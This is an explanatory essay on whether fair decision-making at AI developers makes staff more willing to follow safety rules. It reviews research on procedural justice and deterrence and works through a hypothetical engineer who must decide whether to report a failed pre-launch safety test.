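# Fair process and staff compliance with safety rules at AI developers

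## The rules in question and what fair process means

AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, write rules for their staff about how to secure the models, which tests a model must pass and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Many publish part of these rules as a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Staff have to follow the rules under commercial pressure, meaning the deadlines, competition and financial interests that make safety rules harder to follow. Research on courts, police forces and workplaces has found that people follow rules more willingly when they think those in charge make and enforce them fairly, but how far this applies to AI developers is an open question.

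In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer reruns a safety test two days before a publicly announced launch. The test checks whether the model will help a user break into a computer network, and company policy allows at most 2 successes in 200 attempts. After a late change to the model, it succeeds 9 times. The policy requires staff to report a failure to the head of safety the same day and to hold the release until there is a decision. Nobody else has opened the log. The engineer could report the failure, or she could rerun the test with new random settings until one run comes in within the limit. Rerunning it would take an afternoon, and probably nobody would notice. This would be a workaround, an unofficial way of getting work done that avoids the rule.

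### Three kinds of rule

A security procedure is a rule on access, information handling or the isolation of systems. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company keeps its models in sandboxed environments during research, meaning computing environments sealed off from other systems.

An evaluation gate is a test or review that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes, as a gate for the training stage, that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

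An escalation norm is a rule or shared expectation about who must be told about a problem, how quickly, and who may stop the work. For example, Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. The version it posted in March 2026 added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An escalation norm is of little use unless someone who receives the report has decision rights, meaning the stated authority to make a given decision, such as halting a test.

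These rules differ in how visible a breach is. Copying a file to the wrong machine usually leaves a trace in an access log, and skipping a gate leaves a gap in the paperwork, but an engineer who keeps a concern to herself leaves no record. All three rules can be burdensome to follow. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting stricter security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

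### Fair process, favourable outcomes and good rules

The engineer may send the message because she expects someone to check the logs and punish her if she hides the result. This is compliance through deterrence, which depends on how likely and how severe she expects punishment to be. If she would send it even knowing that nobody would look, because she accepts the rule, her compliance is voluntary. She might accept the rule because the threshold seems sensible to her. She might also accept it because of its legitimacy, the belief that an authority or rule is entitled to be obeyed, which she can hold even if she thinks the threshold should have been 5.

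Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how decisions are made and enforced, as distinct from whether the outcome is favourable. The hypothesis is that a fair process makes the people in charge seem legitimate, and staff then comply voluntarily. Psychologists disagree about why this would happen.

Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, trace the idea of fair process to the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who ran simulated legal disputes in the early 1970s. Participants preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, even when a third party kept full control of the verdict, because they thought those procedures were fairer. The psychologist Robert Folger later used the term "voice" for the chance to state one's view to the person deciding while the decision is still open.

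In the engineer's case, the process can be fair without the outcome favouring her, and vice versa. The reviewers might read her log, question her for an hour, conclude that the 9 successes gave the user nothing beyond a public manual, and launch on time. That process would be fair even though they decided against her. If the head of safety instead cancelled the launch out of a grudge against the product manager, without opening the log, the engineer would get the result she wanted through an unfair process.

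A fair process doesn't guarantee a good rule. A company could set its threshold after wide consultation, apply it evenly, hear every appeal, and still be measuring something that has little to do with danger. This matters for safety because, if fair process does make staff obey willingly, they will obey bad rules as well as good ones.

Procedural justice is a perception, so how fair a process seems can differ from how fair it is. Bobocel and Gosse describe an experiment in which business students judged the same questionable conduct by a manager. The half who also read an excuse for it rated the manager as fairer. *An Actor-Focused Model of Justice Rule Adherence and Violation* (Scott, Colquitt and Paddock, 2008) cites a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of the specific fairness rules explained only about half of the variation in their overall sense of fairness. Staff at an AI developer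 could therefore resent a careful review or like a superficial one.

### The criteria, applied to a release review

The standard list of six criteria for a fair procedure comes from the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who published it in 1980 in work on how groups divide resources. Bobocel and Gosse note that the criteria were largely speculation at the time. Later studies supported them. In one, managers who described performance evaluations they had found fair or unfair mentioned consistent standards and the ability to appeal, much as Leventhal had guessed. They also mentioned two-way communication, which was not on his list.

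In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added four criteria for how the people running a procedure should behave: truthfulness, respect, proper questions and a justification for the decision. They drew these from business students' accounts of looking for jobs. Researchers usually group the four into two, respectful treatment and honest explanation. The table restates each criterion as a question about the engineer's release review.

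| Criterion | What it asks for | Question about the release review |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure across people and over time | Would the reviewers treat 9 successes the same way for a minor product in a quiet month? |
| Freedom from bias | Deciders who set aside self-interest and fixed ideas | Does anyone with a vote gain personally from the launch date? |
| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | Did the reviewers look at the log and talk to someone who understands the test? |
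| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a wrong decision | To whom can the engineer appeal, and would the appeal finish before the launch? |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Did the people who ran the test, and those who would handle any misuse, get a say? |
| Ethicality | A process that fits the moral standards of the people under it | Did anyone press the engineer to describe the failure as something milder? |
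| Respectful treatment | Dignity, and no improper remarks | Did the reviewers treat her as a colleague with a finding or as an obstacle? |
| Honest explanation | Truthful and adequate reasons | Did she hear the real reason for the decision, including the launch date if that settled it? |

The placement of voice in the table is a matter of convention. Most researchers count it under representation, while Scott and colleagues list it as a separate rule.

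Adding up the answers to get a single fairness score would be a mistake. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) turned a list much like Leventhal's into survey questions for the heads of Australian nursing homes, asking for example whether government inspectors had taken notice of what they said. Answers on five of the six facets were consistent enough to combine into one measure, but those on accuracy were not. Only one facet, control, was associated with better compliance at the next inspection. The study uses that term for having a say and seeing it count. On correctability, nearly half of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that it was easy to get a complaint of unfair treatment heard, probably because hardly anyone had used the appeal process. Staff at an AI developer may likewise be unable to judge an appeal route that exists on paper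 but that nobody they know has tried.

A written policy can also settle some of these questions much better than others. Scott and colleagues propose that managers have the least freedom over outcomes such as pay, more over procedures, still more over explanations, and the most over everyday courtesy. If they are right, a safety framework can specify who decides and on what evidence, but whether the engineer gets a candid answer will depend largely on the individual manager.

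### Not knowing, not being able, not being willing

If the 9 successes never reach the head of safety, often the reason will be that the engineer didn't know the rule applied or couldn't follow it, rather than her attitude or the company's culture. She may not know that the rule covers a rerun after a late change, because the policy mentions only "final testing". Or she may know what the rule requires but be unable to do it, because the head of safety is on a flight, no deputy has the authority to decide, and repeating the test properly takes four days when she has two. She may also know the rule, be able to follow it, and decide not to.

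Legitimacy directly affects only whether staff choose to comply. Staff who respect a rule may still break it because they don't know what it requires or can't do it. Clearer text or training fixes ignorance, and a deputy or a faster test fixes inability. Fair process can help indirectly, since a company that explains its rules will have fewer people who misread them, and one that hears complaints will learn sooner that a test takes four days. But a case in which staff could not comply is weak evidence about whether they thought the rule fair, so the cases from AI developers and other industries need sorting by cause before anyone draws lessons from them.

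The engineer's unwillingness can have different causes. She may think the threshold is arbitrary or the reviewers are biased, which are doubts about legitimacy. Or she may think the rule is proper but keep quiet because she fears for her job.

Real reports tend to group lack of knowledge with lack of trust, though the two need different remedies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* says that many current and former insiders it interviewed do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting systems. One interviewee knew little about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them, so distrust kept that person uninformed. Another knew the reporting channel existed but was unwilling to use it, expecting a formal report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

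### Why voluntary compliance matters here

A company could in principle do without anyone's acceptance and rely on punishment. Makkai and Braithwaite write down what that takes. In their model, the deterrent force of a set of sanctions is

Σ (D × Pₖ × Sₖ)

where D is the perceived chance of detection, Pₖ the perceived chance that sanction k follows, and Sₖ how severe that sanction seems. Because the terms multiply, a chance of detection near zero drags the whole sum down with it. If the engineer puts the chance of anyone noticing her reruns at 2%, and the chance of dismissal after that at 50%, the threat weighs on her at 1% of what losing the job would cost her. Against that stands the near certainty of a delayed launch and annoyed colleagues.

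Much of the work at an AI developer keeps D low because it is expert work and moves fast. A supervisor may not be able to tell a justified rerun from a convenient one, and the model may be released before an auditor reads the log. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that employees are often the first people in a position to spot a danger, and potentially the only ones. A company can order its staff to report a failed test because the test leaves a recorded result, but it cannot effectively order them to report a doubt that nobody else knows about.

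This argument applies more strongly to some of the three kinds of rule than to others. Software can log who opened a file, and can often block access, so a developer can enforce many security procedures without caring much what staff think of them. Evaluation gates are harder to enforce, because people have to judge what counts as a pass. Escalation depends most on whether staff are willing to do it. Punishment that people think unfair can also do harm. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told researchers that homes would pay a fine they resented out of the food or medical budget.

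### Direct evidence from AI developers

No published study appears to have measured both whether staff at an AI developer consider its process fair and whether they follow its safety rules. The evidence so far for a link between the two comes from research in other workplaces and reports of individual cases.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The poll is weak evidence here because "AI workers" may be a far wider group than the staff of AI developers, and the question combined safety concerns with concerns about capability and accuracy. The answers also suggest that people kept quiet out of fear, which is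 different from thinking a rule illegitimate.

An anonymous survey may provide better data. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) developed it with Coventry University for employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive, which is close to procedural justice. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published results.

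Other work grades what companies have written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because it promises that employees can report noncompliance anonymously and without retaliation. The score doesn't measure whether anyone has reported noncompliance this way, or what happened to them afterwards.

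Outsiders have also started working inside one developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their task does not include assessing how staff feel about the rules, but the protocol provides for discussions with employees.

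## Why fair process might produce compliance, and rival explanations

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why fair process would make people follow rules, with different practical implications. If giving staff a say works because it sometimes changes decisions, an AI developer has to let them change some decisions. If it works because it shows respect, an attentive manager might be enough. People may also follow rules for simpler reasons that don't depend on fairness, such as fear of punishment.

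Suppose the engineer reported her 9 successes, and the company reviewed them and launched anyway. A month later another model fails another test, and again nobody else has opened the log. Each theory gives a different reason why the first review would affect whether she reports the second failure.

### Control over the evidence

Thibaut and Walker followed their simulated trials with a general theory of dispute resolution in 1978. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that the theory distinguishes decision control, the power to dictate the outcome, from process control, the power to develop and select the information on which the outcome will rest. American courts keep decision control and leave much of the process control to the two sides, while courts using the inquisitorial procedure typical of continental Europe hold both.

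The theory starts from a dispute in which two parties want incompatible outcomes, so they will never agree that one result is correct. Each party knows its own situation better than the judge does. A party that controls its own evidence can explain its situation in full and so influence the result indirectly. Thibaut and Walker thought this made an equitable result more likely. The party therefore considers the procedure fair and accepts the verdict more readily. According to this theory, the engineer would put up with the first launch if she had been free to choose which logs the reviewers saw and to bring in the colleague who designed the test.

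That explains why she might accept a verdict, but not why she would report the next failure. As Sevier points out, Thibaut and Walker did not offer a theory of legitimacy. Their argument explains reporting only if we add that she reports because she expects another chance to influence the result. She would lose that reason to report if her evidence never changed anything.

Thibaut and Walker also limited their advice to conflicts of interest. For disputes of fact, where everyone gains from the right answer, they wanted a neutral investigator to control the evidence, and their main example was science. A release review can involve both kinds of dispute. People may disagree about the fact of whether the model helps users break into networks, and also about whether to delay a product over it, where one team's interests conflict with another's. For mixed disputes, which they considered rare,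 Thibaut and Walker proposed two stages, each with its own procedure. At an AI developer, an independent team could first measure the success rate, and the engineer and the product manager could then argue about what to do.

Some evidence supports keeping advocates out of fact-finding. Sevier describes an early experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker in which people acting as advocates for one side passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while neutral investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts at nearly the same rate.

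### Standing in the group

In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler objected that this view overstates how self-interested people are. They proposed instead, as Bobocel and Gosse summarise it, that people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and infer their standing in a group from how its representatives treat them. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) list three things people look for: whether the authority means well, weighs the facts without bias, and treats them with the dignity due to a full member. People treated this way conclude that the group values them. They identify with it more strongly, and so they cooperate with it.

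An hour of serious questions from the head of safety would therefore matter to the engineer even if she could not change the launch date. It would probably matter more if she had just joined, since De Cremer and Tyler note that newcomers give a lot of weight to signs of how others see them.

Identifying with a group makes people want to help it, but staff can disagree about what helps. An engineer who is proud of her company might report a failed test because good colleagues there do that, or quietly rerun it because everyone she respects is working towards the launch. She may instead care more about her reputation among safety researchers elsewhere, which would make her employer's respect matter less to her. Fair treatment should therefore produce compliance with safety rules only where following them is part of being a good member of the group.

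### Legitimacy and felt obligation

Tyler later applied a related argument to employers. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, links fair process to behaviour through the following chain:

fair procedures → legitimacy → felt obligation → voluntary compliance

Staff who see their company make decisions fairly come to regard it as legitimate, and so feel personally responsible for following its rules, even when nobody is watching. Tyler adds a second explanation, that fair procedures persuade staff that the company's moral values match their own, and they follow its rules because they think it is right to do so.

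This account is most relevant to the unopened log, but Tyler assumes that the company's leaders want staff to follow the rules. If they don't, employees are likely to notice and become less committed to the rules. Tyler suggests that leaders at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, did not want staff to follow the rules.

Employees can also feel obligated to particular people. Tyler reports that employees saw their own supervisors as fair even when the supervisors were carrying out company policies the employees considered unfair. The engineer could feel bound by her team lead's requests but not by a safety framework that executives wrote. If the team lead wants the launch, her respect for him makes her less likely to follow the rule.

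### Trust under uncertainty

Lind and van den Bos (2002), in *When fairness works*, proposed that people rely on fairness when they are uncertain whether to trust an authority. An authority can exploit or exclude the people under its power, so they need to know whether it is trustworthy. Van den Bos explains in *Trust in Social Institutions* that they rarely have enough direct information to tell, because getting it takes long experience. But a few encounters are often enough to form an impression of how fairly the authority's representatives treat them. They use this impression in place of the missing information, and if it is good, they regard the whole institution as trustworthy and legitimate.

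Van den Bos writes about government, law and science, but an employee is often in a similar position. The engineer can't tell what the executives know about a competitor's plans, or what would happen to her career if she stopped a second launch. In *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010) argue that unfair procedures damage trust most when the authority has a lot of power over the person.

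If this theory is right, fair treatment should have the most influence on employees who know the least about how the company behaves. Bobocel and Gosse cite research on virtual teams that fits this prediction. Members who rarely met in person relied more on procedural fairness when deciding how far to identify with the team. An employee who has watched ten colleagues report problems has better evidence than one courteous meeting provides, and should rely on that evidence instead. Employees who judge the company by how fairly they are treated can also be misled, since a considerate reviewer may work for a company that punishes people who report problems.

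Bobocel and Gosse consider the theories complementary and think different motives dominate in different situations. That seems reasonable, but it makes the general idea hard to refute, because almost any benefit of fair process will fit one of the theories.

### Explanations that do not need fairness

Deterrence can easily be mistaken for an effect of fairness, because consistent enforcement and accurate fact-finding are features of a fair procedure and also make breaches more likely to be caught. If compliance improves after a company makes its reviews more consistent, either fairness or deterrence could be the cause.

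Tyler thinks deterrence is fairly weak and cites the psychologist Robert MacCoun's review of drug laws, in which deterrence explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. But people can usually take drugs in private, so this finding is a poor guide to breaches that an access log would record.

Staff may also follow a rule because it is easy. If a company replaced a four-day test with a one-day test, compliance would probably rise even if nobody felt more obliged to comply.

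Staff may also comply because they agree with the rule's purpose. Many people who test AI models for dangers probably chose the work because they care about it, and they might report a failure even if the process were unfair. Tyler accepts that moral agreement is a separate motive, and notes that rules are harder to enforce when people don't consider the banned conduct immoral, as with illegal software copying. Since he also expects fair process to increase agreement, the effects of the two are difficult to separate. The most informative case would be a rule that staff think is pointless, because anyone who follows it when unobserved must have some reason other than its purpose.

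Reverse causation is another problem for surveys. An employee who loves her job may follow the rules and also forgive a curt reviewer, and so rate the company as fair because she is already committed to it. Good pay or a likeable manager could also lead employees to report both fair treatment and compliance.

An experiment can avoid this by controlling which process people encounter. In Hegtvedt's study *Power and Procedure*, 807 adults each read one of eight short scenarios about a manager. The scenarios varied the fairness of the manager's procedures and two other features. Fair procedures made the manager seem more legitimate, and prior commitment could hardly explain this because the manager was fictional. The result supports the link from fairness to legitimacy, but the readers had no burdensome rule to follow.

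### The choice as an inequality

A simple model combines these motives. A person complies when

O + P > C

where O is her felt obligation, P is the penalty she expects for breaking the rule, and C is the personal cost of complying. P allows for the chance of getting caught, as in Makkai and Braithwaite's formula. C includes effort, delay and annoyed colleagues. The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale.

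| Situation | Obligation (O) | Expected penalty (P) | Cost (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, weak obligation | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 is less than 10, so she breaks the rule |
| Ordinary week, stronger obligation | 6 | 6 | 10 | 12 is more than 10, so she complies |
| Deadline, weak obligation | 3 | 6 | 14 | 9 is less than 14, so she breaks the rule |
| Deadline, stronger obligation | 6 | 6 | 14 | 12 is less than 14, so she breaks the rule |

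Under the deadline, an engineer would comply only if her obligation exceeded 8. The company could also help by introducing a faster test. If that reduced the burden from 14 to 11, the engineer with an obligation of 6 would comply, but the one with 3 still would not. Compliance is harder to get when no one opens the log. If an engineer puts the expected penalty at 1, her obligation has to exceed 9 even in an ordinary week.

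Fair process could also raise obligation without changing what anyone does. If the burden of following a rule is 10, the engineer with an obligation of 6 complies and the engineer with an obligation of 3 does not. At a burden of 14 neither complies, and at 8 both do. A study that finds no effect on compliance may therefore have looked at rules that were too easy or too hard to follow for obligation to matter. An effect found in routine work may also disappear in a launch week if the rules become harder to follow.

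The model assumes that the engineer knows the rule and can follow it. It also treats her choice as all or nothing, though she could report the failure late or describe it as minor. Legitimacy and moral agreement both go into O, so the model can't separate their effects on her choice. Some people may also refuse to weigh duty against convenience, in which case they would report the failure however inconvenient it was.

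A more serious problem is that the model treats the three quantities as independent. A deadline can raise the cost, and it can also lower obligation if executives signal that the launch is an exception. Raising the expected penalty can lower obligation too.

### How surveillance might weaken obligation

Tyler argues that heavy monitoring suggests to employees that the company doesn't trust them. They start to see the company as an adversary and feel less committed to it. They also think more about avoiding punishment and less about whether the rule is right, and they have a reason to hide what they do, so the company needs still more monitoring. Tyler draws partly on the economist Bruno Frey, who had made a similar argument about motivation at work.

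Suppose a company starts monitoring its test logs, which raises the expected penalty for hiding a failure from 6 to 9 but lowers the engineer's sense of obligation from 6 to 2. For rules about logged tests, her total motivation drops only from 12 to 11, still above the 10 she needs to comply.

The harm shows up in behavior that leaves no trace. Suppose she has a vague doubt about the model that left no record, and mentioning it to the head of safety has a downside of 5 for her, with no penalty for silence. She mentions it if her obligation is 6 but not if it is 2. Monitoring raises the expected penalty only for acts that leave a trace, but the lost obligation may affect compliance with every rule. An AI developer that tightens its security procedures could therefore get fewer informal warnings.

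This argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Tyler accepts that monitoring and punishment can work if a company spends enough on them. Staff may also see access logs as protection against outside thieves, or be glad that careless colleagues are held to the rules. Staff probably have less reason to take monitoring as an insult if they had a say in its design and know that it covers executives too.

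### Feeling heard without having influence

All these theories are about perceptions, so a company could try to make staff feel heard without giving them any influence. The appeal to managers is clear from Tyler's own argument. Tyler recommends that companies attend to fair procedure even when they "cannot or do not provide workers with the outcomes they desire", and points out that fairness, unlike pay, is not in limited supply.

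Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, found that courts' legitimacy depended most on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less on whether they thought courts let people give their side and decided neutrally. If employees are similar, a head of safety with a warm manner could win acceptance for a launch that executives had already decided on.

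At an AI developer this would do more than mislead staff, because people who feel heard may stop pressing their concerns. The engineer might have taken her log to the board if she had been curtly dismissed, but she might go home if someone listened sympathetically for an hour. Her willingness to accept the decision would then have weakened the escalation norm.

One reply is that legitimacy has to be deserved. A survey can show whether staff believe an authority is entitled to obedience, but its actual entitlement depends on how it makes decisions. If a company fakes consultation, staff may believe it is entitled to obedience when it isn't, and they would be right to stop obeying if they found out.

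Another, more practical reply is that people notice. In 1977 Folger found that under certain conditions giving people voice made them less satisfied with the outcome. Bobocel and Gosse report that he called this the frustration effect.

The moral reply is sound, but it protects nobody while the pretence lasts. The practical reply works only if staff can compare what they said with what the company did. Without written reasons for each decision, they might need several launches to see a pattern, and one launch could do harm. A reasonable test is whether staff would still accept the process after reading the full record of how the decision was made.

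### Predictions when commercial pressure rises

Commercial pressure makes safety rules harder to follow and leads to more decisions that the people who run the tests will dislike. According to Bobocel and Gosse, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found across 45 samples, in *An integrative framework*, that a fair process generally affects people's reactions most when the outcome is bad. Fairness should therefore matter most to staff when commercial pressure is high, which is also when the company has the least time for it.

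After a bad outcome, however, people could think less of themselves if the procedure had been fair, apparently because they could no longer blame the procedure. An engineer who is overruled through a fair process might conclude that her judgement is poor and keep her next doubt to herself.

The table applies each explanation to a developer that is approaching a launch.

| Explanation | Prediction as commercial pressure rises |
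|---|---|
| Control over the evidence | Staff keep reporting while their evidence can still change the decision, and stop once the date is fixed regardless |
| Standing in the group | Respectful treatment keeps staff cooperative even when they lose, unless shipping on time becomes the mark of a good colleague |
| Legitimacy | Staff follow costly rules unobserved until leaders exempt a launch, and then feel less bound at later launches too |
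| Trust under uncertainty | Staff react more strongly to small signs of fair or unfair treatment, especially if they are new |
| Deterrence | Compliance holds where breaches leave a record and managers still punish them, and falls elsewhere |
| Effort | Compliance falls as the added delay grows, however fair the process |
| Prior agreement | Staff keep to the rules whose purpose they accept and drop the ones they think pointless |
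| Reverse causation | A fairer process doesn't change compliance, and committed staff go on both complying and rating the company as fair |

Some cases would distinguish these explanations. Suppose the reviewers listen carefully to the engineer and then overrule her for the fifth time. We would expect her to stop reporting if she does it to influence the result, but to continue if she does it because the company treats her as a valued member. Or suppose a company shortens its test without consulting anyone. Compliance should rise if effort was the obstacle, but hardly change if the obstacle was a lack of legitimacy.

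The evidence is less clear on which staff would react most. Van Dijke and Verboon (2010), in *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, predicted that taxpayers with little trust in the authorities would attend most closely to how fairly the tax office treated them. But in five studies of employees, Brockner, Bianchi, Van den Bos and colleagues found that those who distrusted management responded especially well when both the process and the outcome were good, while those who trusted it responded especially badly when both were poor. At an AI developer, staff who trust management may therefore react worst when it overrules them in a hurry and without explanation.

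## Experiments that changed the process

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on fair process using smoking bans, pay cuts, police supervision and games played for money. Most participants had much less to lose than an engineer whose report would delay a launch, and many of the experiments measured only opinions.

### Explaining an unwelcome decision

In *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, Greenberg (1994) varied how 732 clerical workers were told about a smoking ban at work. The announcements differed in how much information they gave about why the ban was necessary and how much concern they showed for the people it would affect. The workers filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards. More information and more concern each raised acceptance of the ban, and the two together raised it further. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least.

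Employees can easily say they support a ban on the day it is announced, and a questionnaire can't show who later broke it. Rodell and Colquitt (2009) studied a smoking ban three months after it began. Employees who felt they had been treated respectfully supported the ban more, as reported by people close to them, but this was a survey and no one had varied how employees were treated.

An earlier study, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), measured behaviour at three factories of one American company over 30 weeks. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the factories instead of laying people off. The third factory didn't depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay.

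One of the two factories, chosen at random, got a full explanation of the pay cut. The company president expressed regret, showed charts of the company's cash flow, told the workers that everyone at the plant would take the same cut, and answered questions for about an hour. At the other factory, a vice president mentioned the lost contracts, did not apologize, and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

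Head-office staff then counted the stock every week, outside working hours and without knowing the hypothesis. Greenberg measured theft as the share of stock that sales, waste, normal use and depreciation couldn't account for.

| During the ten weeks | Full explanation | Curt explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the meeting | 90 minutes | 15 minutes | No meeting |
| Stock stolen | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
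| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Workers' rating of how fair their pay was (20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

The three factories had similar theft rates before the pay cut and after it ended. During the cut, theft at the factory with the curt explanation was 5.2 percentage points above the rate at the factory with normal pay. At the factory with the full explanation, the gap was 2.0 points, about 60% smaller. Workers who got the full explanation also rated their pay about as fair as before, although it had been cut just as much.

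Deterrence doesn't easily explain the difference, because a worker who stole a tool was presumably about as likely to be caught at either factory. But theft still rose where the president had explained everything. The explanation seems to have limited the damage from an unwelcome decision without making workers more honest than they were before.

Each treatment was tested at only one factory, so this is a quasi-experiment, and the groups may have differed in ways that full random assignment would have evened out. Greenberg acknowledges that workers at one factory might have had stricter norms against stealing or believed more readily that the cut was temporary. The statistical tests, which use ten weekly figures from each factory, can show that theft changed at a factory but can't rule out a local cause.

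A later laboratory experiment with students had a similar result. Those who heard only a curt explanation of their pay rate were more likely to take extra money than those who heard a long one, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*.

The two factory meetings differed in information, sympathy, time for questions and the speaker's seniority, so the study can't show which of these made the difference. It also can't separate sincerity from good delivery, because the president's warmth was partly scripted. Greenberg helped both speakers prepare and supplied some carefully written sentences for their notes.

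Greenberg calls explanation a "totally free" way to reduce theft, but it required about 60 workers to stay in a meeting for an extra hour and a quarter. A company might be reluctant to give up that much staff time two days before a launch.

### Voice before and after the decision

Most experiments on fair process have varied only voice, according to Bobocel and Gosse, though some have varied accuracy or consistency instead. A finding that people like having a voice doesn't show whether they want to influence the decision or just to be heard.

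In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) varied when students could give their opinion on a work goal that an experimenter set for them. Some spoke before the decision, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some never. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

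People valued a hearing even when it could change nothing, and valued it more when it might change something, so both motives seem real. A developer that consulted the engineer after executives had fixed the launch date could therefore expect to gain a little goodwill, at least the first time.

The benefit of voice in the goal-setting experiment might not last. Folger's frustration effect, in which voice leaves people less satisfied, came from research on how people react when someone else divides the pay unfairly round after round. The students in the goal-setting experiment commented on only one goal, so they couldn't see a pattern across decisions, as an engineer who gives her view before every launch could.

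Neither experiment shows how often objections have to succeed for people to keep believing in the process. Objections can't always succeed, since some are wrong. But a company could at least look up how many of the last 20 objections changed a test, a threshold or a date. If none did, further consultation may do harm.

### Rules people chose and rules imposed on them

A company could go beyond asking staff for their views and let them choose the rule themselves. Testing whether this improves compliance is difficult because a group that votes for a rule will contain more people who like it, and they might have followed it anyway.

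Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem by using a game. In each round, two students separately chose whether to cooperate or defect. They earned points according to this table, and 50 points were worth a dollar.

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

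Without the fine, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The fine takes 12 points, or 24 cents, from a player who defects against a cooperating partner. Cooperating can then pay, but only for a player who is nearly sure of the partner. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, the average earnings are

cooperate: 50p + 10(1 − p)

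defect: 48p + 40(1 − p)

Cooperating earns more when 32p is greater than 30, so p has to be above about 94%.

The researchers had 276 students at Brown University play ten rounds in groups of four and then vote on whether to introduce the fine. The computer counted the votes in some groups and decided at random in the others. Everyone learned which had happened, then played ten more rounds. This let the researchers compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

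Among students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round if the vote had decided the matter, and 58% if the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%.

Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself, 4 to the larger number of supporters in groups that chose it, and 14 to the group having made the choice.

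Players also learn from a successful vote that others in the group want to cooperate, which might fully explain the 14 points. To check, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 other students. The computer again imposed the fine on most groups, but this time some of those groups learned that at least two members had voted for it. Supporters in those groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, still well below 82%. This information therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the gap.

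The advantage of a chosen fine lasted all ten remaining rounds among its supporters, at 20 to 32 points, though it wasn't statistically significant in every round. Among opponents, an advantage appeared for a few middle rounds and then faded. The researchers also compared only the groups whose votes had tied, where luck alone decided the outcome. The advantage there was 8 points and mostly not significant, but this comparison covered only 23 of the 69 groups.

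The comparison has a flaw that matters for companies that consult staff and then ignore them. Students with an imposed fine had voted and then seen the computer disregard their votes, so some of the gap could be annoyance at being ignored. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) raises this possibility and offers a method that doesn't require people under an imposed rule to vote.

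The method corrects for the surplus of supporters by weighting each kind of voter by its share of all voters. In the Brown data, which now included the extra sessions, supporters made up 75% of the groups that had voted the fine in, but only 53% of all students whose votes counted. In those groups, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. The corrected average is

0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 40% ≈ 61%

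Under an imposed fine, 48% cooperated, which leaves an effect of about 13 points. The uncorrected comparison would have given 22.

The same researchers then tested voting with a task closer to paid work. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers and could browse the internet whenever they liked. They worked in groups of three and earned either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups chose their pay scheme by majority vote, and a computer assigned one to the rest.

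The pay formula itself made a large difference. When the computer chose it, students solved about 21 sums on the flat payment and about 41 on piece rates. Groups that had voted for piece rates solved about 45 after the correction, a gain of 3.5 that was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the correction, it would have looked like a significant gain of 6.8. The standard error was 2.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about nine sums, and voting may still have had some effect. The journal version, *The democracy effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2024), reaches the same conclusion about both experiments.

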